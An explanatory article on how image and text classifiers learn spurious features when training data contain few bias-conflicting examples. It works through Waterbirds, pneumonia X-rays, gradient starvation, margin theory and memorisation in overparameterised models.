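# Learning from spuriously correlated data with few bias-conflicting examples

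## What are bias-conflicting examples, and why does it matter that they are few?

An image classifier learns to name what a picture shows from a training set of pictures that people have already labelled. In many training sets, a feature irrelevant to the task agrees with the correct label almost every time. If nearly every photograph labelled "camel" also shows a desert, a model can score well by detecting sand, but it will then misclassify a camel in a field. The few training pictures that break the pattern, called *bias-conflicting examples*, are the only direct evidence in the data that sand is irrelevant. The problem also occurs outside image classification. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) gives the example of hate-speech detectors that respond to dialect and so produce a disproportionate number of false alarms.

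### Waterbirds

The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), and researchers still use it, as in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026). Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset and pasted each one onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (every other species). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds appear on land. The remaining 5% of each appear on the other background.

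That gives four kinds of picture, in very unequal numbers. The table shows the number of each kind, from *ExMap* (2024), and the accuracy of two classifiers. The first is an imaginary rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" whenever the background is water. The second is a real model, trained in the standard way, which *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) tested on new images of each kind.

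| Kind of picture | Training images | Share | Background-only rule | Standard model (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% | 72.6% |
| All | 4,795 | 100% | 95.0% | 97.3% |

The background-only rule correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95.0%) and misclassifies the other 240. Its training accuracy makes it look like quite a good bird classifier, even though it uses no information about the bird.

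In Waterbirds, the shape of the bird is a *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the label in both training and test data. The background is a *spurious feature* (some papers call it the bias attribute), a property that agrees with the label in most training examples but may not do so in other data. The correlation is real within the training set but unreliable elsewhere. The 4,555 training images whose background matches the label are *bias-aligned*, and the 240 whose background does not are *bias-conflicting*. The bias-conflicting share of the training set is the *conflict ratio*, here 5%. A *group* consists of all examples that share one combination of label and spurious-feature value, so Waterbirds has four groups.

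A conflict ratio of 5% is relatively high. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran the experiments in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* at ratios of 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and *AIM* (2025) describes a second version of Waterbirds with no bias-conflicting examples.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Standard training is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Each training image i has a loss ℓᵢ, which grows as the model's answer departs from the label. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average loss over all n images, (1/n) Σ ℓᵢ. The 56 waterbirds on land together have 1.2% of the weight in that average.

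Bias-conflicting examples have just as little weight in the average accuracy that people report after training. The model of Liu and colleagues misclassified 27.4% of waterbirds on land, which lowered its average accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group the model classifies least accurately. The two measures can differ widely. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, the same as in the table, but its worst-group accuracy was only 60.0%, compared with 72.6% for the model of Liu and colleagues. A second network, which Sagawa and colleagues trained for only one pass through the data, scored 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst group. Someone comparing only the averages would see a gap of 3.5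 percentage points between the two networks and might well choose the second because it was quicker to train.

Practitioners usually hold back part of the data as a validation set, which they use to compare models and choose settings. But a random sample of a biased dataset has the same bias, as Sagawa and colleagues point out, so the background-only rule would score about 95% there too. They avoided this problem because they were making the images themselves, and could place the birds of each label equally often on land and on water in the validation and test sets. If their validation set of 1,199 images had been as skewed as the training data, it would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, and a single mistake would have changed the accuracy on that group by seven points. So even someone who knows to check the worst group may have too few examples to measure its accuracy reliably.

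A balanced test set also makes a biased model look better than it is, though to a lesser extent. Half of its images are bias-aligned, so the background-only rule still gets 50%. For this reason, Lee and colleagues removed the bias-aligned images from one of their test sets, which consisted of faces.

### Chest X-rays

Waterbirds is artificial, but similar correlations occur in real data. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems and trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia. At Mount Sinai Hospital 34.2% of the images were positive, compared with 1.2% at the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so the hospital an image came from revealed a good deal about its label. Many of the Mount Sinai images came from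 inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and images there were also labelled positive more readily.

Zech and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive image above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking the pooled test images of the two systems by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the images from each system. The metal tokens that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right helped reveal the hospital, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify it.

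A pneumonia network trained on images from both hospital systems scored 0.931 on new images from the same pool, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. When every image comes from one hospital, recognising the hospital no longer helps the network rank them. On images from a third system, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Networks trained on only one of the two systems scored lower in Indiana (0.756 and 0.725), so pooling the data inflated the estimate of the model's performance without making the model itself worse.

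To isolate the cause, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, with pneumonia in 5% of the patients overall. They varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When 5% of the patients at each had pneumonia, the network scored 0.739 on internal test images and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. The Indiana scores are rough because the data contain only 39 cases of pneumonia (the 95% interval for the 0.641 score runs from 0.552 to 0.730), but the gap between internal and external performance is too large to be due to chance.

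Each hospital system is a *domain*, or environment, meaning a part of the data collected under one set of conditions. The spurious feature is the traces that a hospital leaves in its images. The correlation is looser than in Waterbirds, since two thirds of the Mount Sinai images show no pneumonia, but it was still strong enough to inflate the result. Zech and colleagues followed the standard practice of taking training, tuning and test images from the same sources, which did not reveal the problem. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, classifiers likewise lost half of their predictive performance on images from other hospital systems. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* describes testing on the training population as still typical.

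### Rare labels and wrong labels

Two other defects of training data resemble this one. The first is *class imbalance*, which means that one label is rare. Waterbirds also has this defect, since only 1,113 of its training images, or 23%, show waterbirds. A rule that always predicts "landbird" would be right 77% of the time. It would fail on both groups of waterbirds but get every landbird on water right. The standard model in the table instead does poorly on landbirds on water, which have the common label, and well on waterbirds on water, which have the rare one. The background accounts for most of its errors, and the rarity of the label perhaps for the three points between 96.3% and 99.3%. Balancing the labels would not help much by itself. If the waterbirds were duplicated until there were as many of them as landbirds, 95% of each would still be on the matching background.

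Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, separate the two effects with Bayes' theorem. Write y for the label, c for the core feature and a for the spurious one. Then

P(y | c, a) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y).

Class imbalance affects the last factor, and a spurious correlation affects the middle one, which exceeds 1 when a is more common with that label than it is in general. The last factor, the probability of a waterbird, is 0.23. Water is the background for 95% of waterbirds but only 26% of all birds, so the middle factor is about 3.7. If we ignore the bird itself, the probability of a waterbird given a water background is the product of these two factors, or 85%, and given a land background it is under 2%.

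The other defect is *label noise*, where the label is wrong, and its resemblance to bias conflict causes more trouble. A bias-conflicting example has a correct label that matches the bird but not the background, whereas the label of a typical mislabelled example matches neither. Anyone who knows birds can easily tell the two apart. But partway through training, a model that has so far learned only the background has a high loss on both, because the background indicates a different label from the one given. They cannot be told apart by that loss, yet they need opposite treatment. *Denoising after Entropy-based Debiasing* (2022) makes explicit that training should give bias-conflicting examples more weight and mislabelled ones less.

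*Look Beyond Bias with Entropic Adversarial Data Augmentation* (2023) reports what can happen when a method gets this wrong. In the experiment, each class of handwritten digits had its own colour, and 1% of the images were given random labels. One method, which gives more weight to minority examples, reached its best test accuracy at the very start of training, before that extra weight had built up. Even then, its accuracy was far below the best that other methods achieved.

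*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that a model may have to memorise rare, atypical examples to come close to the lowest achievable error. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) adds that the useful ones can be statistically indistinguishable from outliers and mislabelled examples. A later survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), lists this as an assumption of the theory. That seems right, because the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds dataset have something in common with each other and with the 1,057 waterbirds on water, whereas random errors have nothing in common. The pattern is harder to see when there are few examples. If 1% of the Waterbirds labels were wrong, there would be about 48 errors, nearly as many as there are waterbirds on land. Fewer conflicting examples also contain less variety and are easier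 to memorise one by one, which is how Lee and colleagues explain the limited success of methods that simply emphasise them.

The Waterbirds dataset may itself contain wrong labels. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) sorts the same bird species into land and water, and lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee under water. By the rule of Sagawa and colleagues, all three are landbirds. Their names all contain the letters "tern", and terns are waterbirds, so a careless text search probably caused the error. The list doesn't show whether the Waterbirds labels have the same error. If they do, a towhee in front of a forest would be counted among the 56 waterbirds on land, and a method that gave that group more weight would train the model more heavily on a wrong label.

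### Who knows which examples conflict

How much anyone can do about the problem depends on *group labels*, which record the group each example belongs to. Yang and colleagues distinguish three levels of information. At the first, both the training set and the validation set have group labels. Sagawa and colleagues work at this level, though their model does not receive the group at test time. At the second, only the validation set has group labels. Liu and colleagues chose this level because the labels are expensive to collect. Annotating a collection of online comments, for example, requires somebody to mark every demographic identity that each comment mentions. At the third, neither set has group labels, and Yang and colleagues consider this level the hardest and the most realistic.

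The second level can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tuned methods that use no group labels in training, once by worst-group accuracy on the validation set and once by average accuracy. On Waterbirds, tuning by average accuracy lowered worst-group test accuracy from 86.7% to 62.5% for their own method and from 78.0% to 44.1% for an earlier one. A practitioner at this level must also have already suspected that the background was a spurious cue, or there would be no groups to annotate.

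For the third level, Yang and colleagues found a partial substitute. Across six datasets, stopping training when overall validation accuracy peaked lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of 15.0 points, compared with the best possible stopping point. Stopping when accuracy on the worst *label* peaked lowered it by only 1.8 points, and this needs no group labels. But this method can still miss a model that relies on the spurious feature. On data split like the Waterbirds training set, the background-only rule classifies 95% of landbirds and 95% of waterbirds correctly, so accuracy on each label would not reveal the problem.

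## Why does a standard model prefer the spurious feature?

In Waterbirds, the background adds no information about the label once the bird's shape is known, so the middle factor in the formula of Yang and colleagues is exactly 1. A network could classify every training image correctly by shape alone, yet the ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues, which made no training errors, still relied on the background. Such reliance is less surprising when the core feature is noisy, because the background then improves the best possible prediction on the training data. When the core feature is sufficient, the explanation has to lie in how training works.

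### The easier feature comes first

In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) used two artificial datasets to show that a correlation alone does not cause the problem. In most training images, each digit in Colored MNIST has its own colour, and each kind of object in Corrupted CIFAR-10 has its own type of image corruption. They trained networks on each dataset twice with a conflict ratio of 1%, and swapped the target and spurious features the second time. On Colored MNIST, one network was trained to classify the digit and another to classify the colour. The test images contained every combination of the two features equally often.

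| Task | Spurious feature | Accuracy after biased training | Accuracy after unbiased training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the digit | Colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| Name the colour | Digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| Name the object | Corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| Name the corruption | Object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Nam and colleagues call a bias *malignant* if it makes the network less accurate on unbiased test data than training on unbiased data would, and *benign* if it does not. Colour is a malignant bias for a network that learns digits, while digits are a benign bias for a network that learns colours. In their interpretation, a bias is malignant when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core feature. The last column gives some support for this that does not depend on which feature networks choose, since networks also learned colours more accurately than digits, and corruptions more accurately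 than objects, when the data had no bias.

The order of learning differed too. Under a malignant bias, the loss on bias-aligned examples quickly fell to almost zero. The loss on bias-conflicting examples first rose, and began to fall only once the bias-aligned loss was close to zero. The initial rise makes sense if the network is learning colour, because relying more on colour makes it more confident in the wrong label for these examples. Under a benign bias, the two losses were almost indistinguishable throughout. Nam and colleagues based a debiasing method on this difference in timing.

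### Simplicity bias

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) gave "easier" a precise definition in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted the straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as a feature allows, and called the feature simpler if it needs fewer. Their main toy dataset has 50 coordinates, each of which is enough to determine the label. On one coordinate, negative examples lie between −1 and −0.1 and positive examples between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut separates them. On each of the other 49, the two classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

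*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of training to find simple solutions. In its extreme form, it predicts that a network will use only the one-cut coordinate. To test this, Shah and colleagues shuffled the values of chosen coordinates among the examples, which destroyed their relation to the label. Shuffling the one-cut coordinate reduced the network to guessing, while shuffling all 49 others had no effect on its predictions. The network could learn the bands, since it reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the one-cut coordinate and retrained it. They also proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer, where training hardly changes the weights on a three-band coordinate.

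The result also held for images. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten zero above every photograph of a car and a one above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit, and randomising the photographs did not affect their performance. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

In those experiments the simple feature was never wrong, whereas in Waterbirds the background misleads in 5% of the training images. Another of their experiments comes closer to Waterbirds by making the simple coordinate uninformative for 10% of the examples. The best single cut on it was then right 95% of the time, while the seven-band coordinates were always right. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple coordinate and scored about 95% on test data. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, so they had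 fitted most of the exceptions without learning to use the seven-band coordinates.

It is less clear that the spurious features in real data are simple in this sense. Shah and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and there is no obvious way to count the straight pieces needed to tell a forest from a lake. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier demonstrations were confined to semi-synthetic data because there was no general definition of a feature. They define features rigorously, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

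### Gradient starvation

Simplicity might explain why a network learns the background first, but not why it fails to learn the shape later, when it still has bias-conflicting examples to fit. One explanation is that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones, which *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) called *gradient starvation*.

The mechanism follows from the loss function. The two labels are y = +1 and y = −1, and the sign of the network's output f(x) gives the predicted label. The *margin* m = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is right and grows with the network's confidence in the correct label. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Training changes the weights in proportion to the gradient of the loss, and each example's contribution to that gradient is scaled by 1/(1 + eᵐ). This factor is 0.5 when m = 0, meaning the network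 favors neither label, and approaches zero as the margin grows.

Suppose that the two labels are equally common, that 5% of the examples conflict with the bias, and that the network has so far learned to use only the background, but does so as well as possible. It then assigns a probability of 95% to the label that the background indicates. A bias-aligned example now contributes with a strength of 0.05 and a bias-conflicting one with a strength of 0.95. Both favour the core feature, so the average strength in its favour is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, or 19% of the initial 0.5. At a conflict ratio of 0.5%, it would be 2% of the initial value. In both cases, half of the remaining strength comes from the few bias-conflicting examples, which the network can also fit by memorising them.

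Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the phenomenon with two crescent-shaped classes of points in a plane. A network learned a curved boundary that used both axes when no straight line could separate the classes. After a slight shift opened a narrow straight gap between them, the network used only the horizontal axis, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Neither longer training, a different optimiser nor common regularisation methods restored the curved boundary.

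Their formal definition uses two quantities: s, the strength of a feature in the data, and z\*, the network's response to that feature at the end of training. In these terms the background starves the shape if

dz\*(shape) / ds² < 0,

that is, if a stronger background feature leaves the network with a weaker response to shape. Pezeshki and colleagues proved that this happens for two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. The proof assumes an extremely wide network, whose output is almost linear in its weights.

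If confident outputs cause the starvation, a penalty on large outputs should reduce it. Pezeshki and colleagues therefore added (λ/2)·f(x)² to the loss and called the method *spectral decoupling*. They tested it on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender. Blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

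The researchers also tested a two-class version of Colored MNIST, in which a quarter of the labels are wrong and colour predicts the training labels better than shape does. When the colours were mostly reversed at test time, accuracy was 23.7% for standard training and 68.4% for spectral decoupling. A network given only grey images reached 73.0%. This is a weaker test because the core feature is noisy and the researchers tuned the settings on the test environment.

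When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the reversed colours, both networks scored 9.4%, far below guessing. The network with spectral decoupling had therefore learned colour as well, but it was less confident about it, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. They conclude that the harm comes from failing to learn the core feature rather than from learning the spurious one. A theorem in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It expresses worst-group error in terms of the difference between a classifier's reliance on spurious directions and its reliance on core directions, so increasing reliance on core directions lowers the error even if reliance on spurious ones stays the same.

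### Geometric and statistical skew

Models also rely on spurious features that are no simpler than the core feature. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks designed to rule out the usual explanations for this reliance. In these tasks, the core feature always predicts the label correctly and a linear boundary is enough to use it, while the spurious feature takes only two values and is sometimes wrong.

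The smallest such task has four kinds of point, at (±1, ±B), where the first coordinate is the core feature and the second is the spurious one. If a straight boundary can separate the classes, gradient descent (the standard training procedure) on a linear model eventually approaches the *max-margin* classifier, the one with the smallest weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1. On the four points, this classifier ignores the spurious feature completely, however strong the correlation, so the toy model seems to predict that spurious correlations should cause no problem.

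Nagarajan and colleagues found two things missing from this picture. The one they call *geometric skew* comes from the variety of real examples. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they observed that a max-margin classifier needs larger weights as the number of training examples grows, perhaps because a larger sample includes more difficult cases. Classifying the whole training set by the core feature alone therefore takes larger weights than classifying only the few bias-conflicting examples that way. It can be cheaper to use the background for the majority and to let the core feature handle the exceptions. If r is the size of the weights needed for the bias-conflicting examples divided by the size needed for all examples, and B = 1, the weight w on the spurious feature satisfies

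1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1.

When r is 1, w cannot be positive, but when r is 0.01, w is at least 0.8. Reversing the spurious feature would then lower a margin by at least 1.6, enough to turn a margin of 1 into a mistake. The theory predicts that reliance on the spurious feature will grow as conflicting examples become rarer. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a two-class MNIST task with an added background feature, and accuracy on reversed test data fell steadily as they strengthened the correlation.

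*Statistical skew* arises even on the four points, because training time is finite. At the start every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the bias-aligned majority pushes the spurious weight up. Later steps can undo this, but by then the gradients are small. If p is the share of bias-aligned examples and t is the training time, the spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's is at most of the order of ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln t. Halving this bound requires squaring the training time, for example from a thousand steps to a million.

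Real training sets usually have both geometric and statistical skew, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical skew. They made two copies of an image set and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the bias-aligned copy until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Exact duplicates add no variety, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set became more vulnerable to changes in the spurious feature, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10.

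### The preference for large margins

The max-margin classifier does worse once the toy data contain noise. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023), Puli, Zhang and colleagues generated 1,000 training examples with 300 coordinates each. The core coordinate equals the label, +1 or −1. The spurious coordinate is +10 or −10 and agrees with the label 90% of the time. The other 298 coordinates are random noise. After 50,000 passes through the data, a linear model classified every training example correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on test data with the correlation reversed. It classified about 90% of bias-aligned test examples correctly and about 30% of bias-conflicting ones.

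The model prefers the spurious feature because of its larger scale. A margin of 1 requires a weight of 1 on the core coordinate but only 0.1 on the spurious one. Max-margin classification favours small weights, so the model uses the spurious coordinate to classify the majority. The bias-conflicting examples then have negative margins, which the model corrects by putting small weights on many noise coordinates that happen to identify them. Puli and colleagues proved that the max-margin classifier relies more on the spurious feature than on the core feature if conflicting examples are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the spurious feature has a large enough scale. Accuracy on new bias-conflicting examples is then no better than chance. The result does not require the model to have more parameters than training examples, a condition that earlier work had often identified as the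 cause.

In this toy model, a classifier that used only the core feature would give every example the same margin. Puli and colleagues also proved that, with fewer coordinates than examples, a linear classifier with equal margins on all training examples must use only the core feature. They therefore predicted that a loss that discourages very large margins would reduce reliance on the spurious feature. They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which mentions of demographic identities correlate with toxicity.

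| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy, ERM | Worst-group accuracy, four margin-controlling losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages over only two runs, and the researchers used group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. All four losses also beat ERM on every dataset when the researchers chose the settings without group labels.

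### Where the explanations disagree

One of the four losses is spectral decoupling, so its success does not by itself show whether gradient starvation or the margin argument is the better explanation. Puli and colleagues favor the margin argument because spectral decoupling also works in their linear toy model, where an assumption behind the starvation theorem fails. But neither theorem covers the networks that both groups tested. Puli and colleagues' theorem about equal margins assumes fewer parameters than examples, and the networks in their experiments have far more parameters than examples.

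The size of the improvement is also uncertain. ERM's worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 40.4% in the experiments of Pezeshki and colleagues and 72.8% in those of Puli and colleagues, who found that changing the learning rate and weight decay could shift it by more than 20 points. They suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, as their own method does. Some of the doubling that Pezeshki and colleagues report may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline.

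Two accounts of the role of margins appear to contradict each other because they measure different distances. Shah and colleagues object that networks learn a boundary very close to the data when one with a larger margin exists, while Puli and colleagues blame the preference for large margins. In a deep network, training enlarges the margin in the network's internal representation, and Pezeshki and colleagues point out that this margin can be large while the distance in the input is small.

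The accounts differ more seriously about what would help. If statistical skew is the cause, longer training should slowly reduce the model's reliance on the spurious feature, and so should giving the bias-conflicting examples more weight. If the max-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature, longer training only brings the model closer to that classifier. Reweighting does not change the classifier, as Puli and colleagues note, but discarding bias-aligned examples can. In the simplicity-bias account, the preference depends on how many straight pieces the decision boundary needs for each feature, yet the toy models of Nagarajan and of Puli reproduce the problem even when both features need only one.

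In all of these explanations, the spurious feature lets the model fit the majority easily, after which the majority does little to promote the core feature. All of them are compatible with the training order that Nam and colleagues observed, so that observation does not favour any of them. Nagarajan and colleagues conclude that there is no single mechanism even in the easiest tasks, which seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Theory is still moving beyond linear models. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) concerns a problem in which the label depends on whether two inputs match, so no straight boundary can separate the classes.

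### Generative classifiers

If a standard model relies on the background because the background alone brings the loss on the majority close to zero, a training objective that the background alone cannot satisfy should give different results. The models discussed so far are *discriminative*, meaning they learn p(y | x), the probability of a label given the input. A *generative* classifier learns p(x | y), the probability of an input given its label, so it has to account for the whole image, including the bird. It then uses Bayes' theorem to choose a label.

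Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared generative classifiers with standard ones. For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify an image, they added noise to it and chose the label that let the model remove the noise most accurately. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each comment, and chose the label that made the comment most probable. They trained all the models from random weights and used no group labels, even to choose settings.

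| Dataset | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Generative, average | Generative, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but ERM trained from random weights scored far below the 72.6% reached by the model that Liu and colleagues trained. On CelebA, a discriminative model with balanced labels came within half a point of the generative one. On CivilComments, the worst-group score improved, but average accuracy fell by almost eleven points.

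Li and colleagues also measured the gradients during training on CivilComments, which is a fairly direct test of starvation. In the discriminative model, the gradient from majority examples soon vanished, while the gradient from minority examples started high and then decayed. In the generative model, the two gradients stayed at similar levels and rose slightly. Learning to model text was not enough by itself, since a discriminative model that also learned p(x), the probability of the comment without its label, had a worst-group accuracy of 35.4%, compared with 35.7% without learning p(x). Larger discriminative image networks did no better on Waterbirds, so the diffusion model's size probably does not explain its advantage.

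A toy model from Li and colleagues shows when the advantage of generative classifiers disappears. It resembles that of Puli and colleagues, except that the core feature varies around +1 or −1. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, a linear discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class. When the core feature had a standard deviation of 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the spurious feature after as few as 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. When the standard deviation was 0.6, the generative method did worse than logistic regression both on average and on the bias-conflicting examples. The generative method favours the feature that matches the label most consistently, which is the core feature only if that feature is reliable. A diffusion classifier must also run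 its network many times for every possible label, which Li and colleagues say takes an impractical amount of computation.

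## What does the model do with the few bias-conflicting examples?

A large standard network that relies on the background still fits all the bias-conflicting training examples, but what it learns from them may help it little with new images of the same kind. The ResNet-50 that made no training errors on Waterbirds misclassified 40% of the new images in its worst group.

### Memorising the exceptions

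Every photograph contains details that appear in no other, such as the exact position of a wing against a branch. A network with enough parameters can *memorise* an image by linking these details to its label, so that it classifies that image correctly and changes almost none of its other predictions. It can therefore reach zero training error by using the background to classify the majority and memorising the exceptions one by one.

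Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, tested how much of the harm depends on memorisation. They simulated data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the training examples and had a larger scale than the core feature. One version of the data contained little besides these two features, while the other added many random values unique to each example. The model learned the spurious feature first in both versions. Without the random values, it could fit the bias-conflicting examples only by using the core feature, and it then classified new bias-conflicting examples correctly. When the data included the random values, the model instead memorised the bias-conflicting training examples and failed on new ones. Bayat and colleagues proved a matching result for linear models. Puli and colleagues' toy model also included random values like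 these, and this comparison suggests that its failure depended on them. Real photographs always contain unique details, so the version without random values is an idealisation.

Bayat and colleagues measured memorisation in a real network by *self-influence*, which is the probability that the network gives an example's correct label after training on it, minus the same probability after training without it. They estimated self-influence rather than computing it exactly, because retraining the network once for every image would take too long. In a standard network trained on Waterbirds, the bias-conflicting images had higher self-influence than the bias-aligned ones.

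### Larger models and the smallest groups

If memorisation is the problem, a model too small to memorise should do better on the rare groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues tested this by varying model size in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020), a follow-up to the Waterbirds paper. An *overparameterised* model is much larger than it needs to be to fit every training example.

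For CelebA, they trained a small image network, ResNet10, at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds, they kept a pretrained ResNet-18 fixed, computed between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs, and trained a linear classifier on those. In the main experiments they *reweighted* the examples, dividing each one's loss by its group's share of the training set so that all four groups counted equally. In Waterbirds, this gives a waterbird on land about 62 times the weight of a landbird on land.

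The table shows the worst-group error, which is 100% minus the worst-group accuracy.

| Training loss | Model | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted | Best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted | Large models with no training errors | Above 60% | 42.4% at best |
| ERM | All sizes | Above 50% | About 44% |

Average error, by contrast, fell as model size increased. The large models did worst on the smallest groups, blond men and waterbirds on land, although they had fitted every training example in those groups. The small models in the table misclassified 12.4% of the worst group's training examples on CelebA and 17.7% on Waterbirds.

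The small models had learned patterns that worked for both the majority and minority groups. A large model could have learned the same patterns and memorised only the examples that didn't fit them. Sagawa and colleagues therefore asked why training leads large models to a different solution.

### Two properties of the data

The researchers looked for the cause in simulated data, where they could change one property at a time. Each of the 3,000 training examples had 100 noisy copies of the core feature and 100 much cleaner copies of the spurious one. The spurious feature agreed with the label in 90% of the examples. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error of very large models levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers replaced the spurious copies with pure noise, increasing the model's size no longer raised the worst-group error.

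The effect depended on the *majority fraction*, the share of examples that are bias-aligned. Large models did worse on the worst group as this fraction rose. At 50%, where the groups were equal in size, the large models beat all the small ones.

The advantage of small models also depended on how clean the spurious feature was compared with the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues measured this by the *spurious-core information ratio*, the noise variance of the copies of the core feature divided by that of the copies of the spurious feature. The ratio was 100 in the basic set-up, and small models had the advantage only when it was at least about 1.

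Both results fit the hypothesis that training favours solutions that memorise as few examples as possible. Averaging the 100 core copies gives the correct label about 84% of the time, so a model that used only the core feature would have to memorise roughly 480 of the 3,000 examples. The spurious copies reveal the spurious feature almost perfectly, so a model that used only the spurious feature would have to memorise the 300 exceptions. With equal groups, there would be 1,500 exceptions, so a model that used the core feature would have to memorise far fewer examples.

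### The price of memorising in a linear model

Sagawa and colleagues made this argument precise with a linear model. Each example has one core value, one spurious value and N noise values. The core value is the label, +1 or −1, plus noise. The N noise values form a vector with squared length about σ². When N is much larger than the number of examples, the noise vectors of different examples are almost at right angles.

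Training again approaches the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. If one example falls short of this margin by b, the model can correct this by adding b/σ² times that example's noise vector, with the sign of its label, to the weights. This hardly changes the other margins, because the noise vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. Memorising the example this way increases the squared length of the weights, ‖w‖², by b²/σ².

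Suppose that 50 of 1,000 examples conflict with the bias, σ² = 1, the spurious feature has no noise, and the core feature's noise has variance 1.

- A weight of 1 on the spurious feature gives the 950 aligned examples a margin of 1 and the 50 conflicting ones a margin of −1. Each conflicting example needs b = 2, at a price of 4. In total, ‖w‖² = 1 + 50 × 4 = 201.
- With a weight on the core feature instead, about 16% of the examples have a core value with the wrong sign, and many others fall short of a margin of 1. Even with the best choice of weight, ‖w‖² is about 460.

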